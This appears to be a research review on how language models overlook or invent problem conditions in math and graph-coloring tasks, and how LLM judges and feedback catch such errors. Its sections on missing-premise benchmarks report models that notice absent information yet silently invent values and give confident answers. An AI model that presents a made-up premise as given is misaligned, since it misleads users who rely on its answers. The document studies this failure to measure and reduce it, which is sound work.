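*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of deletions with inventions. The paper is mainly about models that accept unsupported facts in a question, but in one experiment models grade solutions to GSM8K problems. Each solution is intact, lacks a required computational step, or contains a plausible but invented supporting fact, and the judge decides whether the answer follows. The table gives the share of solutions that each judge marked invalid.

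| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. Madiraju had expected them to be more lenient toward invented facts than toward deleted steps, since an invented fact at least gives the solution something to rely on. The three smaller judges treated the two errors almost identically, but the largest flagged invented facts about six times as often as deleted steps (*p* < 10⁻⁹).

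The percentages for the 26-billion-parameter judge mean that, out of 150 solutions of each kind, it flagged 44 with an invented fact, 7 with a deleted step and 3 intact ones. The difference between 7 and 3 could easily be chance, so there is little sign that this judge reacted to deletions at all. It caught invented facts more often, but still passed about 71% of them.

The results for the smaller judges are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-3B marked 148 of the 150 solutions with a deleted step as valid, and it may approve almost anything. Madiraju didn't include solutions with plain arithmetic errors, which would have shown whether the model ever rejects a solution. Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest of the four judges, flagged more deletions than the largest did and clearly separated solutions with deletions from intact ones.

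Madiraju suggests that the two skills develop differently as models grow. But the 26B judge also belongs to a different family from the 7B one, ran on different software, and used weights compressed to 4 bits. With only one large judge, the experiment can't separate the effect of size from these other differences.

A judge may also be right to approve a solution with a deleted step. Suppose a correct solution to Mary's problem loses its opening step, 40 × 2 = 80, and begins with 80 + 18 = 98. A reader can infer where the 80 came from, and the answer of 58 still follows from the problem. Madiraju asked the judges only whether the answer follows, not whether every step is shown, and acknowledges that such solutions may legitimately pass.

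A deletion like this leaves all four required conditions in use, so the high pass rates are evidence only that judges tolerate gaps in the working. They don't measure how often the same judges would accept ChatGPT's answer of 40, which comes from overlooking one of those conditions.

### Why a gap may be harder to see

Madiraju explains the largest judge's results by arguing that a judge can examine an inserted claim directly because it is on the page. To notice a missing step, the judge has to reconstruct the intended derivation and compare it with what is written.

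In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) found a similar contrast with stronger judges and harder problems. They started from 450 correct solutions to MATH problems, typically about 13 steps long. In one version of each solution, a language model replaced a middle step with a plausible one that doesn't follow, for example by swapping a quantity or adding an unwarranted assumption. They made four other versions by deleting 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the middle steps. The remaining steps kept their original wording, so the judges couldn't catch either kind of change by checking the final answer.

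When the judges saw the altered step and everything before it, GPT-4.1 flagged 82.7% of the altered steps, o4-mini 92.0% and DeepSeek-V3.1 94.7%. They also flagged 11.4%, 10.4% and 29.6% of the original steps, respectively. After subtracting these false-alarm rates, o4-mini scores highest and DeepSeek-V3.1 lowest.

The judges scored the completeness of solutions with deleted steps from 0 to 4. When 10% of the middle steps were deleted, or about one step, the average scores were between 3.75 and 3.90. When 70% were deleted, or about 6 steps out of a 13-step solution, the averages were 2.95 from GPT-4.1, 2.91 from o4-mini and 3.29 from DeepSeek, so deleting five more steps lowered the average by less than one point. Mittal and Arike suggest that a judge can check a step against what precedes it but has to consider the whole solution to assess completeness, and that judges mistake a coherent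 text for a complete one.

The two results don't share a scale, so they can't show how much harder deletions are to find. Giving a yes-or-no verdict on one step is also easier than scoring a whole solution. When the judges had to find the altered step in the full text, they reported an error in 88–94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40–55% of the perfect ones. The completeness standard is uncertain too. It came from GPT-4.1, which gave the most heavily cut solutions an average of 2.17 even though it saw the deleted steps. Some of those steps may have been easy to infer.

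Judges may also fill in a missing step without flagging it. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example from formal logic, in which a solution concludes that something is controlled because it is operational and has dispensers. The problem includes a rule that connects these facts, but the solution never cites it. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language models judging the solution accepted it. This is an error in a proof that must cite every rule, though in a word problem the same step would usually count as using the rule without stating it.

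*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how models grade university-level proofs, reports that judges sometimes identify a missing assumption but still give generous partial credit. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.9 out of 1.0 to a graph theory proof that lacked a connectedness assumption, and it praised the proof's structure without mentioning the omission. A pass or a high score can therefore mean either that the judge missed the gap or that it found the gap and deducted little or nothing for it.

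Visibility also can't fully explain which errors are caught, because some are hard to catch even when they are written out in full. In Song and colleagues' test, process reward models averaged 50.5 on unnecessary steps, below their 54.4 on missing prerequisites. To recognize either kind of error, a grader has to work out what the solution needs. The wording of an error also matters. In Mittal and Arike's test, the altered steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than those it missed, so an invented event described in plain words may be easier to overlook than a changed number.

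### Omitted premises in other fields

None of these arithmetic tests plants only an overlooked condition. Such a test would not be hard to build. It could use pairs like the two wrong solutions to Mary's problem, one that omits the new plants and one that counts the wilted ones. It could also include conditions that don't affect the final answer, such as the truck's limit of 100 boxes, so that judges couldn't rely on that answer to find the error. For now, the closest evidence comes from other subjects.

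Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in explanations of moral judgments about images. Their omission category also mixes missing critical premises with skipped reasoning steps, but the missing premises include details of the scene. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 39% of the explanations with omissions, 66% of those with hallucinations, 69% of those with contradictions, and 15.5% of those with no planted error.

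Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the same task. They caught 30–68% of the omissions, 50–88% of the hallucinations and 70–94% of the contradictions. Their verdicts on omissions were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the test five times on 50 explanations of each kind, the judge caught 95.6% of the hallucinations but only 28.4% of the omissions, and it never caught more than half of the omissions even once.

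Much of this weakness depends on how the judges are prompted. They found 31% of the omissions with a general prompt and 79% with one that described the types of error, and the false alarm rate on intact explanations was 20% with both. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, they found 90% but also flagged half of the intact explanations. Detection of hallucinations and contradictions changed little between prompts. These results strengthen the objection to Madiraju's wording, since judges who must say only whether an answer follows have no particular reason to look for gaps.

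Park and colleagues warn that readers may have accepted some omissions because the missing premises seemed too obvious to state. Readers could do the same in arithmetic when a solution leaves out a step such as 40 × 2 = 80. They are less likely to accept the omission of Mary's 18 new plants, because no reader would assume a delivery that the solution never takes into account.

Judges show a similar pattern on medical records, though these include things that would be rare in a word problem. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), judges were best at telling intact records from ones with a wrong patient identifier, dose, unit or code, scoring 0.83 to 0.93 on a measure of discrimination. They scored 0.45 to 0.74 for missing steps and misused evidence. A wrong dose resembles a substituted number, so these results suggest that judges can compare a written value with its source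 more easily than they can notice that something is absent.

One remedy is to have the judge list what a text should contain and then check off each item. Comparing in this direction also catches overlooked conditions in word problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that such designs were the best at finding omissions in AI-written clinical notes but the worst at finding inserted errors. A checklist judge scored 0.744 on insertions, below all eight ordinary designs in the study. An automatically refined prompt detected omissions and still scored 0.978 on insertions, but it needs fresh calibration for each setting.

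## What happens when the problem itself is changed

Besides planting errors in solutions to test whoever checks them, researchers can edit the problem and observe the mistakes a model makes in solving it. If they delete a required condition, the model can reach a definite answer only by supplying a replacement, so an invented condition is easy to recognize. They can also add a fact that is irrelevant to the answer or that nothing in the problem supports. These edits cause different failures, some of which are neither overlooking nor hallucination.

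### Taking away a required condition

Olivia answers all ten questions in a mathematics contest that gives 5 points for a correct answer and deducts 2 for a wrong one. She scores 29. How many did she get right? If she got *c* right, then 5*c* − 2(10 − *c*) = 29, so *c* = 7. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote this problem to say that correct answers add points and wrong ones subtract them, without giving the amounts. Without them, the score doesn't determine *c*. In the paper's example of a failure, a model made up point values and answered with a number.

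Tong and colleagues mention two earlier sources of unanswerable word problems: UMWP (2024), which human experts annotated, and TreeCut (2025), which removes one link from the chain of facts leading to the answer. Their own benchmark has 274 problems, and three experts checked them. GPT-5 sorted each response into one of five types, each worth a fixed number of points. The last column applies the types to Olivia's problem.

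| Type of response | Points | What a model might write |
|---|---|---|
| Silent invention | 0 | uses 5 and 2 points without comment and answers 7 |
| Stated assumption | 25 | "assuming 5 and 2 points", then answers 7 |
| Abstention | 50 | the number can't be determined |
| Conditional answer | 75 | (29 + 10*b*)/(*a* + *b*), for *a* points gained and *b* lost |
| Question | 100 | asks how many points each answer is worth |

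The first two responses are both hallucinations because they rely on a premise that the problem doesn't support. But a reader can see what to correct in the second.

GPT-5 averaged 20.1 points. Eight other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and several from Alibaba's Qwen family, averaged between 4.1 and 12.3. These averages set a minimum for the share of silent inventions. Every other type of response earns at least 25 points, so a model with an average of *m* must have invented something silently in at least 1 − *m*/25 of its responses. That minimum is 20% for GPT-5, 51% for the best of the other eight models, and 84% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which scored lowest.

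Yoshida and colleagues studied the same Llama model on intact MATH problems, where only 5.3% of its failures involved an invented condition. Given this gap, the new figures should not be read as ordinary error rates. They show what a model does when a deleted condition leaves it no valid way to reach an answer, not how often it invents facts when the problem is complete.

Some edits change a condition rather than delete it. One problem defines an operation that adds up all the factors of a positive whole number, then asks for the result of applying it twice to 11. The first application gives 1 + 11 = 12, and the second gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28. In the edited version, the definition covers only numbers below 10. A model that still answers 28 has ignored this limit and substituted a wider definition, though the benchmark has no separate category for this error. The error is fairly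 forgivable, since the wider definition is the obvious way to continue.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Models often show signs of doubt before they invent a value. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed one sentence containing a number from each of a set of GSM8K problems and checked automatically that the problem had become unsolvable. Small models typically wrote something like "we need to know" in the first half of a response, then wrote "let us assume" and kept calculating. In preliminary tests, more than 47% of the text came after the first sign of doubt.

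The researchers also tried a prompt warning that information might be missing. The table shows how often each untrained model identified an incomplete problem.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6% | 88.9% |

A one-sentence warning made a large difference, so these models could often find the gap but didn't treat it as a reason to stop. Tong and colleagues found something similar with a version of Qwen3-8B trained only on solvable problems. It averaged 8.8 points on UMWP, which implies that it silently invented conditions in at least 65% of its responses. When the prompt allowed "I don't know" as a reply, the model gave that reply correctly 74% of the time.

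Both groups blame training that rewards only correct final answers, because it never rewards a model for stopping. The evidence is mixed. Answer-only training raised Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score from 83.7% to 93.9%, while its average on the missing-premise benchmark fell from 22.8 to 8.7. For Qwen3-14B, the average fell from 29.2 to 5.3. However, Tong and colleagues had first fine-tuned both models on their own synthetic data, so part of the drop may be the loss of what the models learned from that fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B had no such fine-tuning, and its average rose slightly, from 3.3 to 6.2.

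Training can weaken the habit, whatever its origin. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for stopping early and asking, and then for solving the completed problem, it identified 90.8% of the incomplete GSM8K problems, and its accuracy on complete problems didn't fall. Tong and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-8B's average on their benchmark to 51.7, but the model's GSM8K score was 91.5%, about two points lower than with answer-only training.

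### Adding a fact that doesn't matter

Two well-known tests add information instead of removing it. GSM-IC (Shi et al., 2023) inserts an irrelevant sentence into grade-school math problems. GSM-NoOp (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) adds statements that look relevant but should not affect the answer. Models in both studies did worse with the extra information. *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) reviews this work and notes that the first reasoning models were still distractible, but less so than ordinary language models.

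A solution can also go wrong by using an irrelevant fact, which is different from overlooking a condition or inventing one. Suppose that Mary's problem also mentions 12 rosebushes on sale at the nursery, and a solution adds them to her plants and answers 70 instead of 58. The solution hasn't invented the rosebushes, because they are in the problem, and it hasn't overlooked a condition, because it uses all four that are required. Its mistake is to count the nursery's rosebushes as Mary's.

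But if the solution spells out that role, as in "Mary also bought the 12 rosebushes", it contains a false premise, which counts as a hallucination under the written-premise rule. Xue and colleagues' reconstruction method would probably report a hallucination even without that sentence, because a problem rebuilt from the solution would have to include a reason why Mary owns the rosebushes. A fall in accuracy on GSM-IC or GSM-NoOp is therefore weak evidence about hallucination unless someone also reads the solutions.

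Newer models can still lose accuracy when a prompt contains an irrelevant sentence, at least outside arithmetic. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave 14 models 100 short questions about everyday decisions, with and without a neutral filler sentence. All 14 did worse with the filler, by an average of about 7 percentage points. The drop was 1.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 5.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 16 for Llama-4. The size of the effect is uncertain because, in a separate experiment with six of the models, various kinds of filler changed accuracy by no more than 4 points.

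### Adding a premise that nothing supports

A question can also add a fact by asserting something the problem never mentions. In October 2026, Madiraju attached such premises to questions about GSM8K problems and compared two kinds. A usable premise supplies a quantity for a calculation, such as the price someone charges for each item. An inert premise, such as the person's birthplace, is equally unsupported but gives the model nothing to calculate with. Four models answered 150 items of each kind, once with premises about a person in the problem and once with premises about someone who isn't in it.

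The table shows the results for people who appear in the problem. "Flagged" means the response said the question couldn't be answered from the given information, and "answered" means it gave a definite answer. A response can be both or neither.

| Model | Flagged, inert | Flagged, usable | Answered, inert | Answered, usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
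| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

Across both sets of people, the models flagged usable premises 8 to 30 points less often than inert ones, and answered 9 to 37 points more often when the premise was usable. All 16 comparisons remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. A program scored the responses by searching for phrases, and Madiraju audited only 40 responses by hand. In the audit, Madiraju found that one scoring rule had missed many answers to usable premises, and fixing it made the effect larger.

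In one example, a problem gives the number of items Jones has but no price. When the question began with the premise that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information and that the total couldn't be determined. When the premise was instead that Jones sells each item for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42. It did not mention that the problem gives no price.

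There is a good argument that $42 is the right answer to a conditional question, not an error. Someone who asks "given that each one costs $3, what is the total?" is normally inviting the listener to accept the price. Madiraju acknowledges this reading and cites the philosopher David Lewis, who described in 1979 how listeners accommodate what a speaker takes for granted. The prompt also didn't tell the models to reject premises that appeared only in the question.

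In the formal definition, the dispute is about what belongs to C, the set of stated conditions. If C includes everything in the prompt, the price is a stated condition and using it is correct. If C includes only the story, the price is unsupported and the answer relies on a hallucination, though one that the questioner supplied. The first reading is more natural for ordinary word problems, because a question often contains a condition of its own. The second makes sense when the premise comes from a search tool or another program and the answer is supposed to be based on a particular document.

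The errors in two of the other experiments are harder to excuse. When Madiraju used reading passages instead of word problems, some responses falsely stated that the passage contained the invented premise, which accepting a premise for the sake of argument doesn't require. The other experiment altered Gemma-4-E2B's chain of thought by either deleting an intermediate value or replacing it with a wrong one. The model could have detected the wrong value by checking it against the problem, but flagged it only 34% of the time.

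| Position of the value | Correct answer after deletion | Correct answer after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.6% | 18.6% |
| Middle | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Late | 97.9% | 34.5% |

When a value was missing, the model worked it out again, but when a number was wrong, the model usually continued from it. This result comes from one small model, and the pattern was different when models acted as judges, since the largest judge caught invented facts more often than deleted steps. But the result suggests why an invented condition can survive to the end of a long solution. The condition already supplies a number, so the model may have no missing value to prompt it to recalculate.

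### When the answer reveals the error

In most word problems, it is hard to tell from a wrong number whether the solver overlooked a condition or invented one. It is easier to tell in graph coloring puzzles. Suppose Alice is friends with Bob, Bob with Carol, Carol with Dave, and Dave with Alice. Each will wear a red or blue shirt to a party, and nobody wants to match a friend. One solution is for Alice and Carol to wear red and Bob and Dave to wear blue. Mathematicians call the people vertices and the friendships edges.

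A solver who wrongly believes that Alice and Carol are friends will conclude that the puzzle is impossible, because Alice, Bob and Carol would then need three different colors. A solver who forgets both of Dave's friendships may put him in red, which clashes with Alice and Carol. Forgetting only the friendship between Dave and Alice would not change the answer, since the other three friendships force Dave into blue.

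The reasoning works for any such puzzle. Let *E* be the set of edges and Col(*E*) the set of colorings that satisfy all of them. Each edge is a restriction, so if *E* ⊆ *E*′, then Col(*E*′) ⊆ Col(*E*). An invented edge can eliminate the last valid coloring, but any coloring the solver finds will still be valid for the real puzzle. A forgotten edge can let in a coloring that breaks a rule, but it can't make a solvable puzzle look impossible. A false "impossible" is therefore a sign of invented edges, and an invalid coloring is a sign of forgotten ones. Neither is proof, because a solver with the right edges can still give up too soon or assign a color carelessly.

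In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) gave such puzzles to six reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta. The main set had 500 puzzles with 8 vertices, 4 colors and between 14 and 23 edges, and 306 had a solution. Each puzzle came in a mathematical wording and a wording about friends at a party, and each model tried each version five times. The prompt always listed every edge, so any other edge in a solution was invented and could not be defended as background knowledge.

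The models' errors were mostly false claims of impossibility, except for those of Grok 3 Mini at its highest effort setting, which made only five errors in total. Accuracy varied a lot. On the solvable puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wrong more than 10% of the time with the mathematical wording and more than 20% with the party wording. At its highest effort setting, o3-mini made no errors with the mathematical wording and two with the party wording.

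Puzzles with 4 vertices and 2 colors produced the opposite pattern. The models made 18 errors in 5,670 attempts and never called a solvable puzzle impossible. In ten of the errors they gave a coloring for a puzzle that had no valid one, and in the other eight they gave an invalid coloring for a solvable puzzle. Forgotten edges could explain all 18 errors, but so could careless coloring.

### Finding the invented edges

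To test whether invented edges caused the false claims, Heyman and Zylberberg used programs to search the models' chains of thought, or their explanations where the chain of thought was hidden, for statements that an edge existed. They reviewed by hand those that appeared false, then checked whether the puzzle would have been impossible with the invented edges added.

With the mathematical wording, a search found invented edges in 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 false "impossible" answers, but in only 17 of 143 for Grok 3 Mini at low effort. With the party wording, it found them in 15 of 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. The search probably missed some invented edges, so these counts are minimums, but Grok must often have gone wrong in some other way or without mentioning the edge.

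An invented edge in a chain of thought doesn't prove that the edge caused the answer, since the text may not reflect the computation behind it. Many responses also contained invented edges without wrongly calling the puzzle impossible, because the puzzle really was impossible, it was still solvable with the extra edge, or the model corrected the mistake.

The researchers therefore designed a test that depended only on final answers. They had noticed that when vertices were numbered from 0 to 7, the edge the models invented most often was usually the one between 6 and 7. In the party wording, it was usually a friendship between George and Heather, the last two names on the list. The researchers made two new sets of 400 solvable puzzles, all with 20 to 23 edges. In the first set, every puzzle had at least one missing edge that would make it impossible if added. In the second, the edge between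 6 and 7 was always missing, and adding it always made the puzzle impossible.

If the models' inventions contributed to their errors, errors should be more common in the first set than in the original solvable puzzles, and most common in the second. Almost every model showed this pattern. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini at low effort, invented edges accounted for few of the false claims about the original puzzles but far more of those about the sets designed to elicit them.

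Adding an edge between 6 and 7 makes a puzzle in the second set impossible only if every valid coloring gives the two vertices the same color. The test's weakness is that a model could therefore do badly on this set merely because it tends to give the last two vertices different colors, without treating them as connected. The invented edges in the text make this explanation less likely, but a third set designed around a rarely invented edge would have been a useful comparison.

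The models made more errors on larger puzzles, even at the strongest settings. With 12 vertices and 6 colors, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini at high effort were wrong up to a few percent of the time, again mostly because they falsely claimed that a puzzle was impossible. The edge they invented most often was again the one between the last two vertices. Grok's results with the mathematical wording gave the weakest evidence that invented edges explain the false claims, since they could account for only 9 of 24.

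These findings replaced an earlier theory that reasoning models are weak at exploring alternatives. Heyman and Zylberberg had based that theory only on final answers in their first study, where they found more errors on solvable puzzles that are hard to color one vertex at a time without backtracking. But those puzzles also tend to have more edges, which give a model more facts to keep track of. When the pair later compared puzzles with the same number of edges, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made *fewer* errors on the ones that seemed to need more exploration.

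### Why nobody counted the forgotten edges

Heyman and Zylberberg didn't search the models' text for forgotten edges, because an omission is harder to detect than a false statement. They infer from the final answers that forgetting was much less common. This is reasonable, but invalid colorings may understate how often models forgot edges.

A solver can forget an edge and still give its two ends different colors by luck. A solver who proposes a coloring can also check it against the list of edges and catch the omission, but an answer of "impossible" provides no coloring to check. Models that review their work would therefore tend to correct errors from forgotten edges more often than errors from invented ones. Prompt wording also mattered in the earlier study, where models told to color the graph were generally worse at recognizing impossible puzzles than models asked whether a coloring was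 possible.

### Critics that invent edges

Models can also invent edges when they check a finished coloring. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, had GPT-4 color 100 graphs and criticize its own attempts for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 produced a correct coloring in at least one round for 40 of the graphs, but never recognized one as correct. In 39 cases it rejected the coloring by naming pairs of vertices that it wrongly claimed were connected and had the same color. In the other case, the correct coloring came after the last round of criticism. Only 1 of the 100 final answers was correct, compared with 16 when GPT-4 had a single attempt and no critic.

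In a fuller study, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 500 graph colorings to check. It rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones, and still rejected 71 when the prompt told it to reason step by step first. On 100 correct colorings that the researchers generated themselves, 72 of GPT-4's critiques contained an invented edge and 29 misstated a vertex's color.

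The critic can invent an edge, which adds a false fact to the problem, or misstate a color, which replaces a fact it was given. When a coloring did contain a clash, GPT-4 often missed it and reported an imaginary one in the same critique. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result matters for interpreting detector scores, because a critic that rejects almost everything will catch most wrong solutions even when its explanations are false.

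### What carries over to arithmetic

The party puzzles are word problems in ordinary language, and Heyman and Zylberberg think the same weakness probably affects other kinds of problem. But the facts in a graph are easy to confuse because they are nearly identical and have arbitrary labels, and the largest puzzles list as many as 56 of them. Mary's problem has only four required conditions, which concern different things. The coloring studies are good evidence that reasoning models of early 2025 could invent a fact even when the prompt contained the complete list, but they don't show how often this happens in arithmetic.

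The link between the type of error and the answer also mostly disappears. In a problem about quantities, an invented or forgotten number can push the total up or down. ChatGPT's answer of 40 for Mary's plants could have come from leaving out the 18 new plants or from counting them and inventing 18 that died.

Problems with limits are an exception, because a limit restricts the possible answers as an edge does. Llama's answer of 157 to the egg problem breaks a stated condition, the minimum of 200. A solver who invented a minimum of 400 would answer 469, which satisfies every stated condition but is larger than the correct answer, 313. A solver who invented a maximum of 300 would find no solution. Substituting the answer back into the problem would help a grader tell these errors apart without reading the steps.

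### Conditions that a model represents but doesn't use

A written solution can show that a model didn't use a condition, but not whether the model represented the condition internally. Researchers try to find out with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a problem from the model's activations.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, applied probes to seven open models, using 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants of them. Each variant either lacked essential information or contained a contradiction. One probe predicted whether the problem was really solvable, and another predicted whether the model's text treated it as solvable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first probe scored 0.66 to 0.87, depending on the model, and the second scored 0.83 to 0.94.

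When a model made up a solution to an unsolvable problem, its activations differed from those of an honest refusal mainly in the direction that tracked its text, and less in the direction that tracked real solvability. Hints that a problem might be unsolvable also mostly affected the direction that tracked the text. Depending on the model and the hint, they changed only the prediction about the text in 19% to 55% of cases, and only the prediction about real solvability in 7% to 18%. This fits the behavior of the small models that express doubt and then assume a value.

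These results don't show that the models detected a missing condition. The first probe was trained on the dataset's labels, so it may have picked up traces of the editing, such as awkward phrasing. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 0.66 is also far from a clear signal. And the activations came from the model while it was writing, so they may partly reflect doubts already stated in its output.

The everyday questions in the August 2026 study by Li and colleagues concern conditions that a model should use but doesn't. In a well-known example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models have recommended walking, although the car has to be there. In Qwen3-14B, probes detected with 94.5% accuracy whether such a constraint applied, and in GPT-OSS-20B with 88.0%. But the strength of the signal correlated only weakly with the model's preference for the right answer (0.13 and 0.22,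 respectively).

Li and colleagues then copied an activation from a prompt that stated the constraint into a run on a prompt that didn't. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the log-odds of the right answer over the tempting one by 6.4, which multiplies the odds by about 600. Copying the activation had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers conclude that such models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it when choosing an answer.

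This is only indirect evidence about overlooked conditions, because the car-wash constraint is background knowledge that the problem doesn't state. The 14 models' accuracy ranged from 69% to 93% without the constraint, and from 86% to 97% when the researchers added it to the prompt in one sentence. GPT-OSS-20B reached 94%, so it could use the constraint when the prompt stated it, even though copying one activation at one layer didn't help. The probes learned to separate two versions of each question, and they may have relied partly on differences in wording.

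The errors that remained even with the constraint in the prompt are closer to overlooking a condition, but the probing experiments didn't examine them separately. A direct test in arithmetic would use a problem such as the one about the eggs to check whether the minimum of 200 is still detectable in Llama's activations as the model writes 157, and whether strengthening that signal changes the answer to 313.

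## Whether naming the error helps to correct it

Most attempts to reduce overlooked and invented conditions change only the model's input text, whereas strengthening a signal inside the model requires access to its activations. Researchers give the model feedback on a finished solution or add a warning to the prompt before it starts. If distinguishing the two errors is useful in practice, feedback that names the right error should repair more solutions than just telling the model it is wrong, and a warning about one error should mostly prevent that error.

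### What details add to a second attempt

In 2023 Xue and colleagues sent ChatGPT different messages about its own solutions and scored its revised answers. They asked it to double-check every solution, but sent the other messages only for solutions flagged by RCoT, their method of rebuilding the problem from the solution. In one version, they told ChatGPT only that its answer was wrong. In the full version, they also listed the conditions it had ignored or invented, or identified the question it had misread.

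| Message to ChatGPT | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 51.3% | 76.7% |
| "Double-check", after every solution | 79.3% | 42.7% | 77.6% |
| "Wrong", after flagged solutions | 80.0% | 52.3% | 78.9% |
| "Wrong", with the specific mistakes | 82.0% | 55.5% | 79.6% |

The general instruction made no measurable difference on GSM8K, but it lowered accuracy by almost nine points on the multiple-choice AQuA problems. Xue and colleagues suggest this is because a model with no information about its mistake may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the same instruction cut accuracy on AQuA from 53.3% to 26.3%.

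On GSM8K, the verdict alone on flagged answers added 1 point, and the details added 2 more. Two points is about 5 problems in each of the researchers' three samples of 256. The effect is small but in the same direction on all three collections.

In the seashell problem, ChatGPT counted 2 shells per group instead of 2 per person. When told to double-check, it apologized, repeated the calculation and answered 12 again. When a message identified the false condition, ChatGPT multiplied by the 9 people in each group and reached the correct answer, 108.

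The computing time used for feedback could also be used in other ways. Xue and colleagues tested voting, in which ChatGPT solved each problem 30 times and they took the most common answer. This gave 81.6% accuracy on GSM8K, while one pass of their own method gave 82.0% using about a third as much text. Across their seven datasets, however, voting averaged 83.5% and a single pass of their method averaged 79.4%. Three passes combined with voting reached 84.5%, so the two approaches seem to correct partly different mistakes.

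### Why feedback from people worked better

Xue and colleagues also read ChatGPT's GSM8K solutions and wrote feedback themselves. ChatGPT reached 94.6% with their explanations and 86.3% when they removed the explanations and left only the verdict.

People could explain the errors, and they also knew which answers were wrong. Both experiments used the same wording to tell the model only that its answer was wrong, but accuracy was 80.0% when RCoT chose which solutions received this feedback and 86.3% when people did. The 6.3-point difference presumably arose because people chose more accurately. Someone who objects only to wrong answers can't lead the model to change a correct one, and a model told that its answer is wrong can rule that answer out. A user who doesn't already know the solution lacks this advantage.

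Adding human-written explanations to the verdict raised accuracy by another 8.3 points, compared with 2 points for RCoT's explanations. Of the 21% of problems ChatGPT originally got wrong, it corrected about a third with the verdict alone and about three-quarters with the full human feedback. Accurate details therefore seem to help a great deal beyond the verdict itself.

Naming overlooked or invented conditions may not account for all of that gain. In the researchers' sample of 100 failures, these errors and misread questions made up 45%. If the explanations had repaired all of these, and the other 55% had improved only at the rate for a bare verdict, the feedback would have repaired about 64% of the failures, not the actual 74%. Either GSM8K failures contained more of these errors than the sample did, or the explanations helped with other mistakes too.

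A human explanation can also give away part of the solution. For one problem, the person explained to ChatGPT that it needed only the number of books and movies "you have read/watched", which left a single subtraction.

### A wrong diagnosis

That message was about the "crazy silly school" problem, which also shows how automatic feedback can fail. ChatGPT had treated some of the 21 movies watched as repeat viewings, so it subtracted the 7 books from 17 movies and answered 10 instead of 14.

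RCoT was right to flag the solution, but because its reconstruction was faulty, it misidentified the error as ChatGPT's assuming that the person *has* 11 books and 21 movies. Its explanation was that the size of the series doesn't show that the person owns the books, but ChatGPT's solution had never relied on that.

The message also included the real conditions, among them the 21 movies watched. ChatGPT apologized but quoted the size of the series as the true condition, made the same assumption about repeat viewings and answered 10 again. After the human told it to disregard the size of the series, it subtracted 7 from 21 and got 14.

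The correct repair was to ignore a stated condition, but RCoT's standard instruction is to consider all of them. That instruction suits the problem of Mary's missing plants, but it is bad advice when the solver's mistake was to use an irrelevant fact, because a list of true conditions can't show which ones to leave out.

Precise labels aren't always necessary, though. In the problem about Lana's nickels, RCoT reported the same swap as both an ignored condition and an invented one, and ChatGPT corrected its answer to 9. Either message alone might have been enough, since each would have included the true stack size of 8.

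### Naming the type without the details

A message can also name the type of error without identifying the faulty step. Li, Wang and colleagues tested such hints in 2024 on EIC-Math, their collection of solutions with planted errors. They report that naming the error type raised average correction accuracy by 47.9%.

The 47.9% figure is a relative increase. It matches the paper's results averaged over six models and two collections of problems, where accuracy rises from 33.2% to 49.1%, or 15.9 percentage points. But the lower average comes from prompts with worked examples and the higher one from prompts without them. With no examples in either prompt, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 49.1%, a relative increase of 42%. With examples in both, it rose from 33.2% to 43.8%, a relative increase of 32%.

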